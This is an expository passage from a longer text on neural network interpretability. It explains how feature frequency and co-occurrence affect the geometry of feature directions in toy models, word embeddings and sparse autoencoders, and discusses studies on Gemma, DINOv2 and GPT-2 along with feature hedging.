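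Frequency also affects how much space a feature gets. Elhage and colleagues varied the frequency of one of five features arranged in a pentagon. The other four moved away from it when it became more frequent and moved closer when it became rarer. Below a certain frequency, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the rare feature's vector shrank to zero, meaning the network no longer represented it. That feature would have no meaningful place in a plot of feature directions.

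### Ten thousand words in a small layer

The toy models suggest that co-occurring features are placed side by side only when the model is short of dimensions. But plots of latents from language models regularly show groups of related features. Prieto and colleagues argue that the toy data were too simple to produce these groups. Elhage and colleagues correlated features in separate pairs, whereas in real text the topic affects how often thousands of words appear, so a fairly small number of directions accounts for much of the variation.

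To test this, they kept the toy network and replaced the invented features with words. They took WikiText-103, a large collection of Wikipedia text, removed very common function words, and kept the 10,000 most frequent of the remaining words. Each sample covers 20 consecutive records, where a record is a line or paragraph, and consists of 10,000 zeros and ones that mark which words occur anywhere in it. This gave about 1.6 million samples for training and 180,000 for validation. The network compresses each sample into m numbers and rebuilds it, with the loss

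‖f − ReLU(WᵀWf + b)‖²

The features are known exactly, as in the toy models, but their frequencies and correlations are those of real text. The rebuilt value of word i is

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ fⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ) + bᵢ), summed over all the other words j

The first term is the signal, which comes from word i itself, and the sum is interference. In the earlier readout formula, every direction had length one, so the signal alone was enough and interference could only make the readout worse. Here training also sets the lengths of the directions.

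In the example where A and B share a direction and each has length 1/√2, the signal for each is only ½ when both are on. Interference from the other adds the remaining ½, giving the correct value of 1. Ten words that always occur together could each have a squared length of one tenth and get the remaining nine tenths of their value from the other nine words. Prieto and colleagues call this *constructive interference*. They show that if the data vary along no more than m directions, the best network without a ReLU rebuilds the data perfectly. The interference on word i is then exactly (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ, the part of fᵢ missing from the signal, with values measured from their averages.

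Real text only approximates this condition, so absent words still receive some interference. The ReLU and a negative offset remove most of it. The two mechanisms can therefore work together, even for the same word.

### Why small layers and weight decay favour sharing

A network that uses the ReLU to filter out interference needs much larger weights than one that relies on correlations. Filtering requires directions of length close to one, so the squared lengths of d directions add up to about d. A network that relies on correlations can use a projection onto m dimensions, for which the squared lengths add up to m. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the totals are about 10,000 and 200, so the average squared length is about 1 with filtering and 0.02 with the projection.

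*Weight decay*, a common training setting, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of all squared weights. It therefore favours the arrangement that uses correlations, as long as the reconstruction is about as good.

A narrow layer has a similar effect because interference can no longer be filtered out. Even in the best possible arrangement, 10,000 unit vectors in 200 dimensions have a typical overlap of about 0.07, positive or negative. If a sample contains 100 of the words and the signs are random, their combined interference with another word's readout is about 0.07 × √100 = 0.7, which a ReLU can't reliably distinguish from a true signal of 1. In 800 dimensions the same calculation gives 0.34, and an offset can remove much of it.

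Prieto and colleagues first showed the change on twelve artificial features correlated like the months of the year, each most likely to occur with its neighbours. With fewer than six dimensions, the directions formed a circle, as in a network without a ReLU. With six to ten dimensions, they formed opposite pairs. Six dimensions are just enough for six such pairs. With twelve dimensions, the directions were all at right angles to each other. The correlations in the data were the same throughout, so one cannot infer how strongly features are correlated from the arrangement of their directions alone.

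The results for words were similar. With 200 dimensions, a UMAP plot of the columns of W had distinct clusters for verbs, proper names, sports and other categories. With 800 dimensions the clusters were weaker, but they returned when the network had weight decay. Across a range of layer sizes, networks with weight decay kept their clusters as the layers got wider. The network reconstructs many of the clustered words poorly, so a word's place in a sensible cluster does not mean that the network stores it well.

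The plots used 15 neighbours, a minimum distance of 0.01 and cosine similarity. The small minimum distance partly explains why the clusters are compact. Because cosine similarity ignores length, a word with a very short direction, which contributes little to any activation, looks the same on the plot as a word with a long one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, sorted the 4,000 most frequent words into the categories shown by colour, and the researchers corrected the groups by hand. UMAP received only the directions, not the categories, so the agreement between clusters and categories is evidence that the directions carry meaning.

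Prieto and colleagues found the same clusters with a second body of text, OpenWebText, and in a small two-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They trained the transformer to list the words that had appeared so far in a passage. Like the original task, this rewards storing which words occur together, so it is a weaker test than training a network to predict the next word.

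In a sample of 20 records, two words count as co-occurring even if they are paragraphs apart. When Prieto and colleagues enlarged the samples, a decoder without a ReLU could reproduce more of what the full network rebuilt, which suggests that constructive interference had become more useful. A language model layer stores what is relevant at one token, and it is not obvious which sample size best approximates this.

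### The circle of months

In the Wikipedia samples, "January" occurs with "February" and "December" more often than with "August". When Prieto and colleagues ran PCA on the twelve month columns of the raw data, the months lay on a circle in calendar order. PCA of the twelve month directions in a network with 1,000 dimensions gave the same circle. No two of these directions were exactly perpendicular, yet a linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98. (R² is the share of a feature's variance that a decoder recovers, with 1 for perfect recovery.)

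The vectors for seasonal words point towards those of the months they occur with. For example, "Christmas" overlaps with "December". If "Christmas" is the only word in the input, the network reconstructs it with a value of about 0.2 instead of 1. In real passages, words such as "December" and "day" add much of the missing value. Interference from other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation samples that contained "Christmas".

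If a passage names every month but not Christmas, the network does not output "Christmas", because the twelve months' contributions nearly cancel. The months lie on a circle, so for each month that overlaps positively with "Christmas", the opposite month overlaps negatively by about the same amount. In a December passage that doesn't mention Christmas, the negative offset keeps the network from outputting "Christmas". This arrangement also makes the network underestimate "Christmas" when the word appears in an unusual context.

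"Beatles" is a more extreme case. The network barely reconstructs the word when it appears alone, but reconstructs it with an R² above 0.5 when it appears alongside the band members' surnames. In a direction plot, the dot for "Beatles" would lie near the dots for the surnames because the network partly reconstructs the word from them.

A circle in a PCA plot is a poor measure of how much the directions overlap. For example, twelve unit-length directions, one for each month, might have cosine similarities of 0.05 × cos(30° × k), where k is the number of months between them. No pair has a similarity above 0.043, which is hardly more than chance in a layer of 1,000 dimensions. But the pattern is consistent, so PCA would draw a perfect circle. Only the two axes' share of the variance would hint at how faint the pattern is. They hold 23% of it, compared with 18% for perpendicular directions.

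Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle mathematically for word embeddings, which are vectors learned from co-occurrence alone. If Pᵢ is the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ is how often words i and j occur near each other, these methods in effect work from the table

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

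An entry is zero if the two words are independent and positive if they occur together more often than chance. The axes of the embedding are the leading eigenvectors of this table. For months, the entry depends almost entirely on the interval between them, and the eigenvectors of any such table are sine and cosine waves around the year. The slowest pair of waves, with one cycle per year, makes the circle. Faster waves have smaller amplitudes and add ripples, which a plot of the first two axes leaves out. Historical years don't wrap around, so the theory predicts an open curve for them.

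*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries. For example, it derives the circle of fifths, a standard arrangement of keys in music, from chord co-occurrence.

Karkada and colleagues then removed all the co-occurrences between months from the table. They left out "May", which is also a verb. With 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Other words preserved this order, since "ski" tends to appear with winter months and "beach" with summer ones. Adding a handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months, but adding the numbers from one to seventeen was not.

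Two words can therefore have similar directions because they occur with the same other words, even if they never occur together. A co-occurrence score for the pair alone, such as phi, would not show this. Prieto and colleagues also found circles that do not come from co-occurrence, in networks that do modular arithmetic on uncorrelated inputs. The directions in these networks encode numerical values needed for the calculation.

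### Frequent and rare words

With squared error, failing to represent a word that occurs in 10% of samples raises the average loss per sample by at most 0.09, the variance of the feature. For a word in 0.1% of samples, the maximum is 0.001. When space is short, training can therefore reduce the loss most by representing the frequent words first.

Prieto and colleagues tested which of 10,000 words a linear decoder could recover from an 800-dimensional layer, with an R² of 0.5 as the threshold. It recovered the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 could be recovered only by a decoder with a ReLU. Presumably, neither decoder recovers the remaining 5,405 to that standard.

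They also compared the months with the first ten Roman numerals, which are rarer. For each group they added up the squared dot products between its members and took the square root, a measure that is zero when all the directions are perpendicular. In small layers both groups had an ordered arrangement. As the layer grew, the months became almost perpendicular first, while the Roman numerals still lay in order. (A caption in the paper's appendix has this the other way round, but the main text and its plots agree with each other.)

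These two findings seem to conflict. Prieto and colleagues use the term *linear superposition* for features that overlap but that a linear decoder can still recover, and they associate it with constructive interference. The months lost their arrangement first, though one might expect the most frequent words to keep theirs longest if they are in linear superposition.

These findings are compatible because a linear decoder can succeed with different arrangements of the directions. It succeeds if correlated words make one another easier to decode, or if a word has a dimension almost to itself. A layer of 800 dimensions has room in principle to give each of 522 words nearly its own dimension.

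Frequency alone can also decide the test. Suppose that every word has a direction of length one and that interference adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every readout. The noise is present on all inputs, including the many that lack the word. A linear decoder can't remove it, so its R² is the variance of the feature divided by the variance of feature and noise together. A decoder with a ReLU and an offset of −0.3 clears nearly all the noise on inputs without the word, at the price of reading about 0.7 instead of 1 when the word is present:

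| Share of samples with the word | R² of the linear decoder | R² with the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 0.90 |

The interference is the same for all three words, but without a ReLU only the frequent one is well above the threshold. The result for the 522 words may be due as much to their frequency as to any special arrangement.

The findings suggest that as a layer gets wider, frequent words are the first to get nearly independent directions, and their clusters and circles fade. Rarer words seem to keep sharing directions with the words around them, so their clusters last longer. In a direction plot of a layer of moderate size, we should expect the tightest topical clusters among words of middling or low frequency. The evidence for this order is thin, because it comes from two groups of words that differ in their correlations as well as in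 their frequency.

### Agreement between training runs

If correlations in the data determine how features are arranged, networks that start from different random weights should end up with the same arrangement. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, a study of why small changes to an input can fool a classifier. The features in their toy network are k classes. The network receives several numbers as evidence for each class, compresses them into m dimensions, and must identify the class with the most evidence.

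They trained ten networks under each of three conditions. In the first, all the inputs were independent. In the second, each class had a partner whose inputs were active at the same time. In the third, the classes were arranged in a ring, and each sample favoured one part of it, so that every class tended to be active with its neighbours. For each network they computed the cosine similarity of every pair of class directions, then correlated these lists between networks. Ten networks give 45 comparisons, and the averages were:

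| Classes and dimensions | Independent | Partners | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 in 2 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 30 in 10 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 90 in 30 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Separate runs produce much the same arrangement when correlations link all the classes. When the inputs are independent, it is mostly chance which classes end up close together in a given run. Partners have an intermediate effect that shrinks as the number of classes grows, probably because they constrain so few of the similarities. With 6 classes, 3 of the 15 pairs are partners, but with 90 classes, only 45 of the 4,005 pairs are.

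Runs can agree even when correlated features do not lie close together. In this classifier the partners ended up at right angles, as they did in the toy models when there were enough dimensions. The classifier has to determine which of two active classes has more evidence, and overlap between them would make that comparison harder. But the word network only has to reconstruct the words that are present, and overlap between words that occur together helps it do so. In their survey, Shi and colleagues also conclude that the arrangement depends on the distribution of the features and on the training objective, not on correlation alone.

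Stevinson and colleagues also trained image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output. The similarities between class directions were consistent across runs, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99, and "cat" was closer to "dog" than to less similar classes. This consistency disappeared when they started from a network already trained on millions of images. That network classified almost every picture correctly, its classes were about equally far apart, and their order varied randomly between runs. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that classes lie close together in the output layer when the network tends to confuse them. If so, a cluster of class directions may reflect the network's mistakes more than which classes occur together.

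This is a reason to compare direction plots from several training runs. Neighbours that recur in each run probably reflect the data or the task, while those that appear in only one may be accidental, even if their labels seem related.

### Frequency in word embeddings

Well before the work on superposition, researchers noticed that a word's frequency affects where training places its embedding. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), Mu and Viswanath observed in 2018 that trained word embeddings share a large average vector and a few dominant directions, and that these encode how common a word is more than what it means. Removing them improved the embeddings' performance on other tasks. If they aren't removed, a PCA plot may sort words by frequency along its first axis, and a cluster at one end may contain words that share only their high frequency.

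A language model also learns an embedding for each token in its vocabulary, a vector from which it starts processing that token. A plot of these vectors is a direction plot in which each feature is "this token is the word X". In *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) compared the distances between words' vectors with several kinds of similarity between the words, at many points during the training of two open models, Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B.

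In most cases, agreement with human judgements of meaning and with grammatical classes peaked or levelled off after about 15% of training. Agreement with frequency rank rose steadily until the end, so words of similar rank kept moving closer together long after the semantic groups formed. Late in training, the pairs that moved closer together the most were rare technical nouns and their plurals.

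The positions of rarer words also still depended partly on their random starting positions. Papadimitriou and Prince divided the 1,000 most frequent words into ten groups of 100. The final distances between words had lost all correlation with the initial distances only in the most frequent group. Most of the vocabulary is rarer than any of these 1,000 words, so some of the fine arrangement in a plot of the whole vocabulary probably comes from the model's random initialization.

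Frequency could not be fully separated from other properties. The most frequent words are mostly grammatical words such as "the" and "of", which may move together because of their grammar rather than their frequency.

According to earlier work cited in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026), frequent tokens in language models have shorter embeddings than rare ones, whereas in the word network of Prieto and colleagues a frequent word such as "Christmas" gets a long vector. These findings don't conflict, because the two kinds of network perform different tasks, but they would affect a plot based on Euclidean distance in opposite ways. In a language model, the common words would tend to gather near the origin, and part of what looks like a cluster could just be a group of short vectors. Cosine similarity avoids this, though the shared average vector can still make unrelated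 words look alike unless the researcher subtracts it first.

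## How closely feature directions follow co-occurrence in trained models

In the word network of Prieto and colleagues, words that often occur together tend to have similar directions. To test whether larger models do the same, researchers compare how often autoencoder latents co-occur with how similar their directions are. One study reports a link 954 standard deviations from chance, while another reports a correlation that explains 8% of the variance. These results are compatible, since a weak correlation can still be far from chance. However, an autoencoder can produce such a link by itself, so the link may not come from the model.

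### Lobes in a language model

Li and colleagues examined an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They ran 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large public collection of text and code, through the model. They took up to 1,024 tokens from each document and split them into blocks of 256, counting a latent as firing in a block if its value exceeded 1 on any token. They used these counts to compute a co-occurrence score for every pair of latents, then divided the latents into groups, which they call lobes, using spectral clustering. The clustering did not use the latents' directions.

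They then coloured a t-SNE plot of the directions by lobe. With two lobes, latents for code and mathematics filled one side of the plot and latents for English text filled the other. With three, the English side split into one part for short messages and dialogue, such as chat and parliamentary proceedings, and another for scientific papers. The positions came from directions and the colours from co-occurrence, so the match is evidence that direction and co-occurrence are linked.

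Counting by block makes latents look more common than counting by token does. This autoencoder uses 41 latents per token on average, so an average latent is active on 0.25% of tokens. If those tokens were scattered at random, the latent would appear in 47% of blocks. The true figure is probably lower because latents concentrate in certain documents, but many unrelated pairs will still appear in the same blocks by chance.

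Li and colleagues tried five scores, which treat such pairs differently. Besides Jaccard similarity and the phi coefficient, they used simple matching (the share of blocks in which both latents fire or neither does), the Dice score (twice the shared count, divided by the sum of the two latents' totals) and the overlap coefficient (the shared count divided by the smaller total). The table applies all five to the invented chemistry passages from earlier and to two pairs of unrelated features:

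| Score | Chemistry and formulas | Unrelated, each in 800 of 1,000 | Unrelated, each in 10 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple matching | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| Jaccard | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Dice | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Overlap | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Phi | 0.54 | 0 | −0.01 |

Only phi ranks the related pair first. Simple matching gives rare features high scores because they are usually absent together, and the Dice score and overlap coefficient, like Jaccard similarity, are biased towards common features. Phi also agreed best with the feature directions in Gemma. However, the lobe for code and mathematics appeared with all five scores, so the coarsest division does not depend on which score is used.

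### The strength behind 954 standard deviations

Li and colleagues tested in two ways whether latents that occur together have similar directions. In the clustering test, they grouped the latents by the cosine similarity of their directions and compared the result with the grouping based on co-occurrence, using *adjusted mutual information*. This score is about 0 when groupings agree only by chance and 1 when they are identical. Their score was 954 standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels.

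For the classifier test, they trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on 80% of the latents to predict a latent's lobe from its direction. They then measured its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its success rates on the separate lobes, on the remaining 20%. This was 74 standard deviations above what random directions gave.

A number of standard deviations measures how safely we can rule out chance, and it grows with the size of the sample as well as with the strength of the link. Among 16,384 latents, chance produces so little agreement that even a faint link is hundreds of standard deviations away from it. The paper plots the scores themselves without stating them in the text, but we can estimate what scores would produce these figures. If all lobes are the same size, standard formulas for the spread of chance results give roughly:

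| Number of lobes | Adjusted mutual information at 954 standard deviations | Balanced accuracy at 74 standard deviations | Accuracy by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.07 | 94% | 33% |
| 5 | 0.10 | 72% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 49% | 10% |

On this estimate, the clustering test found a weak link between direction and co-occurrence, and the classifier test found a fairly strong one, although the clustering result is far more statistically significant. Clustering by direction finds the most pronounced groups, which may have little to do with co-occurrence. The classifier learns from examples, so it can find the differences in direction that separate the lobes, even if they are small.

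Like the clusters found by the clustering program, the clusters a reader sees in an uncoloured direction plot need not be groups of latents that fire together. The lobes may be easy to see once someone has coloured them in.

Li and colleagues also compared individual latents with their nearest neighbours. Latents with more similar directions had higher phi coefficients, and the relationship was weaker in layer 0 than in layer 12.

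### Pairs of latents in an image model

Fel and colleagues looked for the same link among the latents of their DINOv2 autoencoder. For each pair, they multiplied the two latents' values on every patch and summed the products. This raw co-activation correlated at 0.28 with the similarity of the two directions, so it explains about 8% of the variance. When they drew lines between the most co-active latents on a UMAP plot of the directions, the lines formed a tangle across the whole plot instead of staying within clusters. They concluded that co-activation influences the arrangement but does not dominate it.

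In that plot, the 50 latents that contribute most to dividing an image into objects form a cluster. They all respond to outlines, but of things as different as animal ears, towers and sea urchin spines. Few patches can contain both an ear and the edge of a tower, so these latents probably have similar directions because they detect the same kind of thing, not because they fire together.

Fel and colleagues add that some positive correlation may be unavoidable. Multiplying each pair's co-activation by the dot product of its directions and summing the results gives the total squared length of the reconstructed activations, which cannot be negative. But this sum includes each latent paired with itself, and those terms are always positive. Without them, the sum can have either sign, so the argument guarantees a positive link only if the comparison includes the self-pairs.

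Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, separate the two parts. They define the *effective interference* between two latents i and j, with directions dᵢ and dⱼ of length one, as

Iᵢⱼ = (dᵢ · dⱼ) × πᵢⱼ × Mᵢⱼ

where πᵢⱼ is the share of inputs on which both latents are active and Mᵢⱼ is the average product of their values on those inputs. Suppose that two latents have a cosine similarity of 0.5. If they are both active on 1% of inputs, with values of 1, their effective interference is 0.005. It is also 0.005 if they coincide on only 0.01% of inputs but with values of 10. Two latents with a cosine similarity of 0.9 that never fire together have an effective interference of zero. A direction plot reflects only the first of the three factors, so it can place two latents side by side although neither ever disturbs the other.

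### Co-occurrence on a single token

In 2024, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom used a stricter definition of co-occurrence for language models: two latents must be active on the same token. They studied GPT-2 Small, with seven autoencoders of 768 to 49,152 latents on layer 8, and Gemma 2 2B. They scored each pair of latents by Jaccard similarity, linked the latents in a graph, and removed the weakest links until no connected group had more than 200 latents.

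Most latents ended up with no links. In wider autoencoders, the remaining groups were smaller and contained a smaller share of the latents. Clarke and colleagues also compared how often each pair of latents fired together with the rate expected if the two were independent. Many pairs fired together less often than expected. Some did so more often, but such pairs became less common as the autoencoders widened. In their view, wider autoencoders have more specific latents, which can fire more independently.

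Co-occurrence declines partly because the number of active latents per token levels off at about 30 as autoencoders get wider. With 30 of 768 latents active, an average pair is active together once in about 680 tokens, but with 30 of 49,152 it is active together once in about 2.8 million. The limit of 200 also makes the cut-off for a link differ between autoencoders, so group sizes are not strictly comparable. The comparison with independence is better evidence because the rate expected under independence also falls with width.

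A single unusual token can also create groups. Clarke and colleagues had to exclude Gemma's beginning-of-sequence token from the counts because so many latents fired on it.

The surviving groups often make sense. One in Gemma contains latents for "one of", "some of" and "all of". Phrases such as "many of" activate the "some of" and "all of" latents together, with strengths that depend on how large a share the phrase implies. But these groups are based only on co-occurrence, so they don't show whether their members have similar directions.

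The researchers who found circles of days and months in language models found them by grouping latents by cosine similarity. When they used Jaccard similarity instead, they found no interesting groups. Clarke and colleagues, however, did find groups for months and for days of the week in GPT-2 Small using Jaccard similarity. Of the about 2,000 groups that cosine similarity produced in the language model Mistral 7B, only the days and months were clearly of interest.

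### Why the answers differ

The three studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Li and colleagues | Fel and colleagues | Clarke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Gemma 2 2B (text) | DINOv2 (images) | GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B (text) |
| Latents must fire within the same | Block of 256 tokens | Image patch | Token |
| Main score | Phi | Sum of products of values | Jaccard |
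| Comparison | Lobes with directions | Pairs with directions | Pairs with chance |

The difference between lobes and individual pairs may be enough to reconcile the two studies that measured directions. Suppose that Gemma has two lobes of 8,000 latents each, and that the average cosine similarity is 0.01 within a lobe and 0 between lobes. Suppose also that individual pairs vary around these averages with a standard deviation of about 0.02, as random directions do in 2,304 dimensions. Whether two latents share a lobe would then explain only about 6% of the variance in their similarity, less than the 8% in DINOv2.

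Yet each latent is more similar on average to its own lobe than to the other, by 0.01, give or take 0.003. Comparing the two averages would assign nearly every latent to the right lobe. About 25 of a latent's 30 nearest neighbours would also come from its own lobe, enough for t-SNE to draw the lobes as two largely separate regions. A plot of thousands of latents can therefore clearly show a link that is barely noticeable in single pairs.

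Raw co-activation also gives frequent latents too much influence. The DINOv2 autoencoder uses 8 of its 32,000 latents per patch, so an average latent is active on 0.025% of patches. Two independent latents of that frequency are active together on one patch in 16 million. Each is active 4,000 times as often with a latent that is always active, such as the three that encode position in the image. Those large counts carry no information about direction and probably lower the correlation.

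*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) makes the same criticism of raw co-activation and adds one that also applies to phi. Latents may fire together because they jointly represent one continuous feature, or because they represent separate features that tend to occur together. The score is the same in both cases, but we expect similar directions mainly in the first.

The window used to count co-occurrence matters for images as well as text. Fel and colleagues found "Elsewhere" latents, which fire on the patches around an object but not on the object itself, and stop firing when the object is removed from the image. A latent for rabbits and a latent for "rabbit elsewhere" would almost always occur in the same images but never on the same patch. Each image in their study has 261 tokens, so counting by image would have used a window close in size to the 256-token blocks that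 Li and colleagues used.

Counts on single tokens can also miss latents whose directions overlap strongly. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes *feature absorption*, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some tokens. For example, a latent for cities in the United States might fail to fire on "New York" because a latent for New York fires instead. The New York latent's direction must then include the general feature as well as the specific one. If these two components are equally large and perpendicular, the latents have a cosine similarity of 0.71 but never fire on the same token. A search by direction would connect them, but a search by Jaccard similarity on single tokens would not. Both would probably fire somewhere in a block of 256 tokens about American cities.

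The kind of network may also matter. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) measured how similar each latent's direction is to that of its nearest neighbour. In language models, the similarities were well above those of random directions, but few were extremely high. In Inception-v1, an older image classifier, a meaningful fraction of latents had a neighbour in almost the same direction. One possible reason is that several latents divide a continuous visual feature, such as the angle of an edge, into small ranges. Such latents would be close together in a plot of directions, although those for different angles would seldom fire on the same image patch.

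The studies differ in several ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters most. Only the choice of score has been tested on its own. Li and colleagues changed it while keeping the model, texts and window the same.

### Correlations that the autoencoder adds

Latents are only estimates of features, and an autoencoder can distort their directions in a way that follows co-occurrence. Chanin and colleagues call this distortion *feature hedging*. It arises when an autoencoder has fewer latents than there are features and some features are correlated.

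Suppose a general feature is active alone on 30% of inputs and together with a specific feature on 10%. The specific feature never occurs alone. Both have strength 1, their directions are perpendicular, and the autoencoder has only one latent. If the latent points exactly along the general feature, it reconstructs that feature and misses the specific one, for a mean squared error of 0.10. If the latent tilts towards the specific feature, so that its component along that feature is 0.30 times its component along the general one, the error falls to 0.07. Training to minimize this error therefore leads to a latent that mixes the two features rather than matching either one.

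Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by training such autoencoders. In a similar example, with a general feature active on 25% of inputs and a specific one active on a fifth of those, the specific component was about a quarter as large as the general one. The latent learned one feature cleanly when the two were independent, but took on a negative component of the other when they were negatively correlated. A stronger sparsity penalty could keep features with a weak positive correlation from mixing, but it didn't help when one feature implied the other or when the correlation was negative.

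Hedging could produce a cluster in a direction plot even if the network's own directions have none. Take twenty chemistry features whose directions are all perpendicular, and suppose that each is correlated with the feature "is scientific prose", which has no latent of its own. If each chemistry latent takes on a component of that feature a third as large as its own, any two of the latents have a cosine similarity of

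(⅓)² / (1 + (⅓)²) = 0.1

t-SNE could draw them as a tight island, as in the earlier example of twenty latents with this similarity. The sign of the component makes no difference, because the product of two negative components is also positive. Latents for twenty features that all tend to be absent from scientific prose would move together in the same way, even if no two of those features ever occurred on the same token.

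To measure hedging in a real model, Chanin and colleagues trained autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They then added 64 latents to each and continued training, and also continued training copies without the new latents. If an old latent's direction contained part of a feature that a new latent now tracks, the further training should remove that part. The old latents' directions changed along those of the new latents by more than chance at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents, and the effect was largest at widths of 4,096 and below.

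In one case, researchers added a single latent to an autoencoder with 8,192. The new latent learned to respond to style sheet links in web page code. Of the old latents, one for "rel", an attribute used in such links, lost the largest component along the new latent's direction.

Hedging is another possible reason why the groups that Clarke and colleagues found shrink as autoencoders get wider. It changes both a latent's direction and the part of the autoencoder that determines when the latent fires, so a latent that has taken on part of a second feature may also fire on inputs with that feature. Narrow autoencoders hedge more, so their latents could co-occur more often than the network's features do.

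### Autoencoders with too few active latents

An autoencoder can mix correlated features even if it has a latent for each. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trace this to *L0*, the average number of latents an autoencoder uses per input. They created data with five perpendicular features, one of which was positively correlated with each of the other four. On average, two features were active. They gave the autoencoder five latents that already pointed in the right directions, then continued training with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each took on a component of the feature they were correlated with. With an L0 of 2, the autoencoder learned all five features correctly.

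A larger test used data with 50 features, about 11 of them active at a time. With L0 limited to 5, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one with the true directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct directions are not a local minimum of the expected error, so training moves away from them wherever it starts.

This seems to contradict the earlier work on hedging, which found that L0 mattered little compared with width. But that work measured only how much mixing the old latents lose when 64 new ones are added. If the features already have latents and the autoencoder cannot use enough of them at once, adding more would remove little of the mixing.

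Nobody knows how many features are active in real models, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest computing the average absolute cosine similarity between latents at different values of L0. Mixing correlated features raises this average, and in their artificial data it was lowest at the true L0. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the average was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for one autoencoder design and 250 to 300 for another.

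The autoencoder that Li and colleagues used on the same layer has an L0 of 41. If the estimate is right, its latents probably contain mixtures of correlated features, and some of the match between lobes and directions comes from the autoencoder. One weakness of the estimate is that the true directions in the artificial data were perpendicular, so the least similar latents were also the most accurate. If correlated features have overlapping directions in Gemma, as they do in the word network, the most accurate latents would not be the least similar ones. However, simple classifiers that used only a few latents also performed best near an L0 of 200, which supports the estimate.

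Either hedging or the model's own arrangement could explain the difference between layers 0 and 12. An autoencoder processes one token's activation at a time, so it can only mix features that are correlated on single tokens, while Li and colleagues counted co-occurrence over 256 tokens. Hedging could still produce their lobes through features that stay active throughout a document, such as "this is code", because each code latent could take on part of such a feature. Layer 0 activations contain little context from other tokens, so they probably include fewer of these document-wide features. We would therefore expect a weaker link between co-occurrence and direction at layer 0 under either explanation.

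To make their autoencoder's latents more stable between runs, Fel and colleagues required each direction to be a weighted average of real activations. An average over patches that contain a rabbit also includes whatever tends to appear with rabbits, so this constraint alone should produce some link between co-occurrence and direction. That makes the low correlation more surprising, unless frequent latents obscured most of the link in the raw counts.

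Some autoencoder designs instead push the directions of latents that fire together towards right angles. Costa and Tolooshams analyse one that has no offset and uses the same unit-length directions to read an activation and to rebuild it. If two active latents have values z₁ and z₂ and their directions have a cosine similarity of ρ, the readout for latent 1 is z₁ + ρz₂. This is correct only if ρ is zero, so training pushes ρ towards zero. An autoencoder with an offset, an adjustable reading strength or separate directions for reading can compensate in other ways and keep the overlap. In their experiments on Pythia-160M, a small language model, the constrained designs did reduce the overlap among co-active latents. A direction plot from a constrained autoencoder could therefore hide a link between features that exists in the network.

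These comparisons may miss features that always occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate two such features without further assumptions. An autoencoder may give them a single latent, which leaves one dot in the plot and no two directions to compare.

The word network has no autoencoder, and its correlated words still cluster, so hedging cannot explain all such clusters. How much it contributes in Gemma is unknown, but researchers could test this by repeating Li and colleagues' comparison on the same layer with autoencoders of different L0. If the link between phi and direction weakened as L0 rose from 41 towards 250, the autoencoder would probably be responsible for part of that link.

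## Why one cluster need not be one feature

Suppose a cluster in a direction plot is genuine, meaning that the latents' directions overlap and the network's own features overlap in the same way. The number of features in the cluster is still unknown. The dots may represent separate features, pieces of a single feature, or combinations of features that have no dot of their own.

### Many features in one cluster

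Bricken and colleagues used UMAP to plot the latents of three autoencoders, with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents, trained on the same network. The plot had tight clusters for Arabic script, base64 (a way of writing computer data in letters and digits) and many other kinds of text. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extended the method from that one-layer network to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model, where related latents also lay close together.

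Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a network has an ideal set of features, many of which form clusters with very similar directions, and that a small autoencoder covers each cluster with a few less specific latents. In their smallest autoencoder, a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose makes words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. The largest has separate latents for "the" in machine learning and "the" in abstract algebra. The first makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, and the second makes "quotient" and "subgroup" more likely. These latents probably have similar directions, but a reader who treated them as one feature would miss that they predict different words.

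Features in a cluster need not occur together either. Bricken and colleagues suggest that features have similar directions when they have similar effects on the output. A network might have several features that fire on full stops, each in a different kind of text. No two of them would fire on the same token, but all would predict a space and a capital letter, so their directions could be very similar.

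### One feature spread over many latents

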